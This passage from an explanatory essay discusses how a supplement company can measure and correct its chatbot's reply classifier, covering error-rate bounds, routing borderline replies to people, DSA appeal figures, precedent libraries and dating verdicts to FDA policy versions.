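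*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) measures how much reviewers agree with one another separately from how often they match a reference set judged by specialists. According to the paper, low agreement suggests an unclear policy or poor training. High agreement with many errors means that the reviewers share a misunderstanding, which rewriting an ambiguous phrase will not fix.

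The size of the test limits how low an error rate it can establish. If a classifier makes no mistakes on *n* randomly chosen clear texts, its true error rate is probably below 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence. For example, if it wrongly blocks none of 300 clearly lawful replies, its rate of wrong blocks on such replies is probably below about 1 percent, but with only 50 replies that upper limit rises to about 6 percent.

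### Sending doubtful replies to a person

A borderline reply has no right verdict, so the company may want a person to decide. The classifier first has to identify the reply as borderline, and its stated confidence is a poor indicator of that. In the Reddit study, confidence stayed between 0.95 and 0.99 even on cases where the model reversed its classification.

Models are also bad at noticing when they lack a fact. In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models pictures with text, along with a platform's rule, and asked whether each case was decidable or depended on missing information about the audience or purpose. The best model reached an F1 score of only 64.5 percent, averaged over the two answers. A supplement filter should therefore not rely on the model alone to ask for the rest of the label. The surrounding program can check whether the product page and the customer's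 question are present and mark the reply as doubtful if they aren't.

A company that runs its own model can also use the probes described in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026). These are small added models that use a classifier's internal state to estimate how likely each verdict is to depart from the company's policy. One probe handles "safe" verdicts and another handles "unsafe" ones. A probe given only the classifier's score found fewer of the violations the classifier had missed, so a company that rents its classifier from a vendor would get less from this method.

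Referral works only if it is rare. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that large platforms can carefully review only a tiny fraction of decisions and largely forbid frontline reviewers to use discretion. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a common division of labor, in which models settle easy cases quickly and give human experts reasons to weigh on hard ones. In a chat, a customer asking about zinc will not wait an hour for an answer. The assistant can send a safer wording immediately, and a reviewer can decide later whether the original was acceptable. If it was, the assistant can use it with the next customer.

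### Appeals, precedents and dated versions

A statute's borderline cases become clearer over time because people dispute decisions, courts publish reasons and agencies amend their rules. A company can copy parts of this process.

Appeals reveal mistakes. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, users can challenge a platform's decision with the platform and then before an independent body. Platforms have reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). People mostly appeal when they think they have a case, so this is not the error rate for all decisions. The Act also forbids platforms to decide complaints solely by automated means, according to a member's question in the European Parliament, *Enforcement of the Digital Services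 Act (DSA)* (2026). A supplement company could likewise involve a person in reviewing appeals, since a classifier that reviews its own decision is likely to repeat it.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, gives more detail in its *Transparency Report* (2026). It reviewed 100 removals under platforms' policies on restricted goods and services and disagreed with 65 of them. But in 72 percent of its more than 10,200 decisions on all subjects, it found for the user by default, without judging the case, because the platform had not supplied the content. Its decisions do not bind the platforms.

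Appeals work less well for a chatbot. Customers don't know when the filter has replaced an answer with a reworded one, and they may be pleased to receive a disease claim. On a social network, third parties can report what the platform wrongly left up, but nobody else sees a private chat. The company therefore has to look for under-blocking itself by reading a random sample of allowed replies.

Recorded precedents help with consistency. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a filter for the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu around a library of 40,000 decided posts about antagonism between men and women. The system finds the 16 decided posts most similar to a new one. Each one that is similar enough counts as a vote for its own label, and if none is, the post goes to a person. When a policy revision changed the right label for 20 percent of the posts, the team updated the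 library without retraining any model. The system's average recall fell from 83.9 to 82.8 percent, while a conventionally trained classifier's fell from 76.6 to 65.6 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the library, because someone had to supply new labels for it and the conventional classifier apparently got none.

Similarity to earlier examples is also a weaker guide than legal precedent, because a judge can distinguish an earlier case by its reasons. "Supports immune health" and "supports immune health during the cold and flu season" are very similar but need opposite verdicts. The Xiaohongshu system stores the reasons for people to check, but only the labels count in its vote. A supplement filter that used precedents would need both claims from many such pairs in its library, and probably a second model to compare the reasons.

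Recording the policy version behind each verdict keeps old verdicts from being mixed with new ones. Tian and colleagues tie every label to a fixed version of the policy. When Pinterest changes a policy, specialists judge the reference set again under the new text, so the company can see which verdicts change before it alters any classifier. A supplement company needs the same record for changes in the law. FDA reversed its position on pregnancy claims two days after its rule took effect, and a company with an undated test set could not tell which verdicts predated the reversal.

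A date alone may not show whether a label was acceptable, because FDA gave large firms until January 7, 2001, to bring existing claims into line with the new rule and small firms until July 7. In March 2001, the same old label could be acceptable from a small firm but overdue for change at a large one. Each entry should also record the authority behind it, since FDA's regulation, unlike its guidance, is binding.

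None of this gives the company's decisions the force of law. A court hears both sides and can bind the parties, and an agency making a rule has to consider objections from outsiders. A company's reviewers hear mainly from colleagues, who may have an interest in bolder claims. If the reviewers allow "maintains natural killer cell function" two hundred times and FDA then objects, their records will show that the company was consistent, but could also help FDA argue that the company meant to make the claim.
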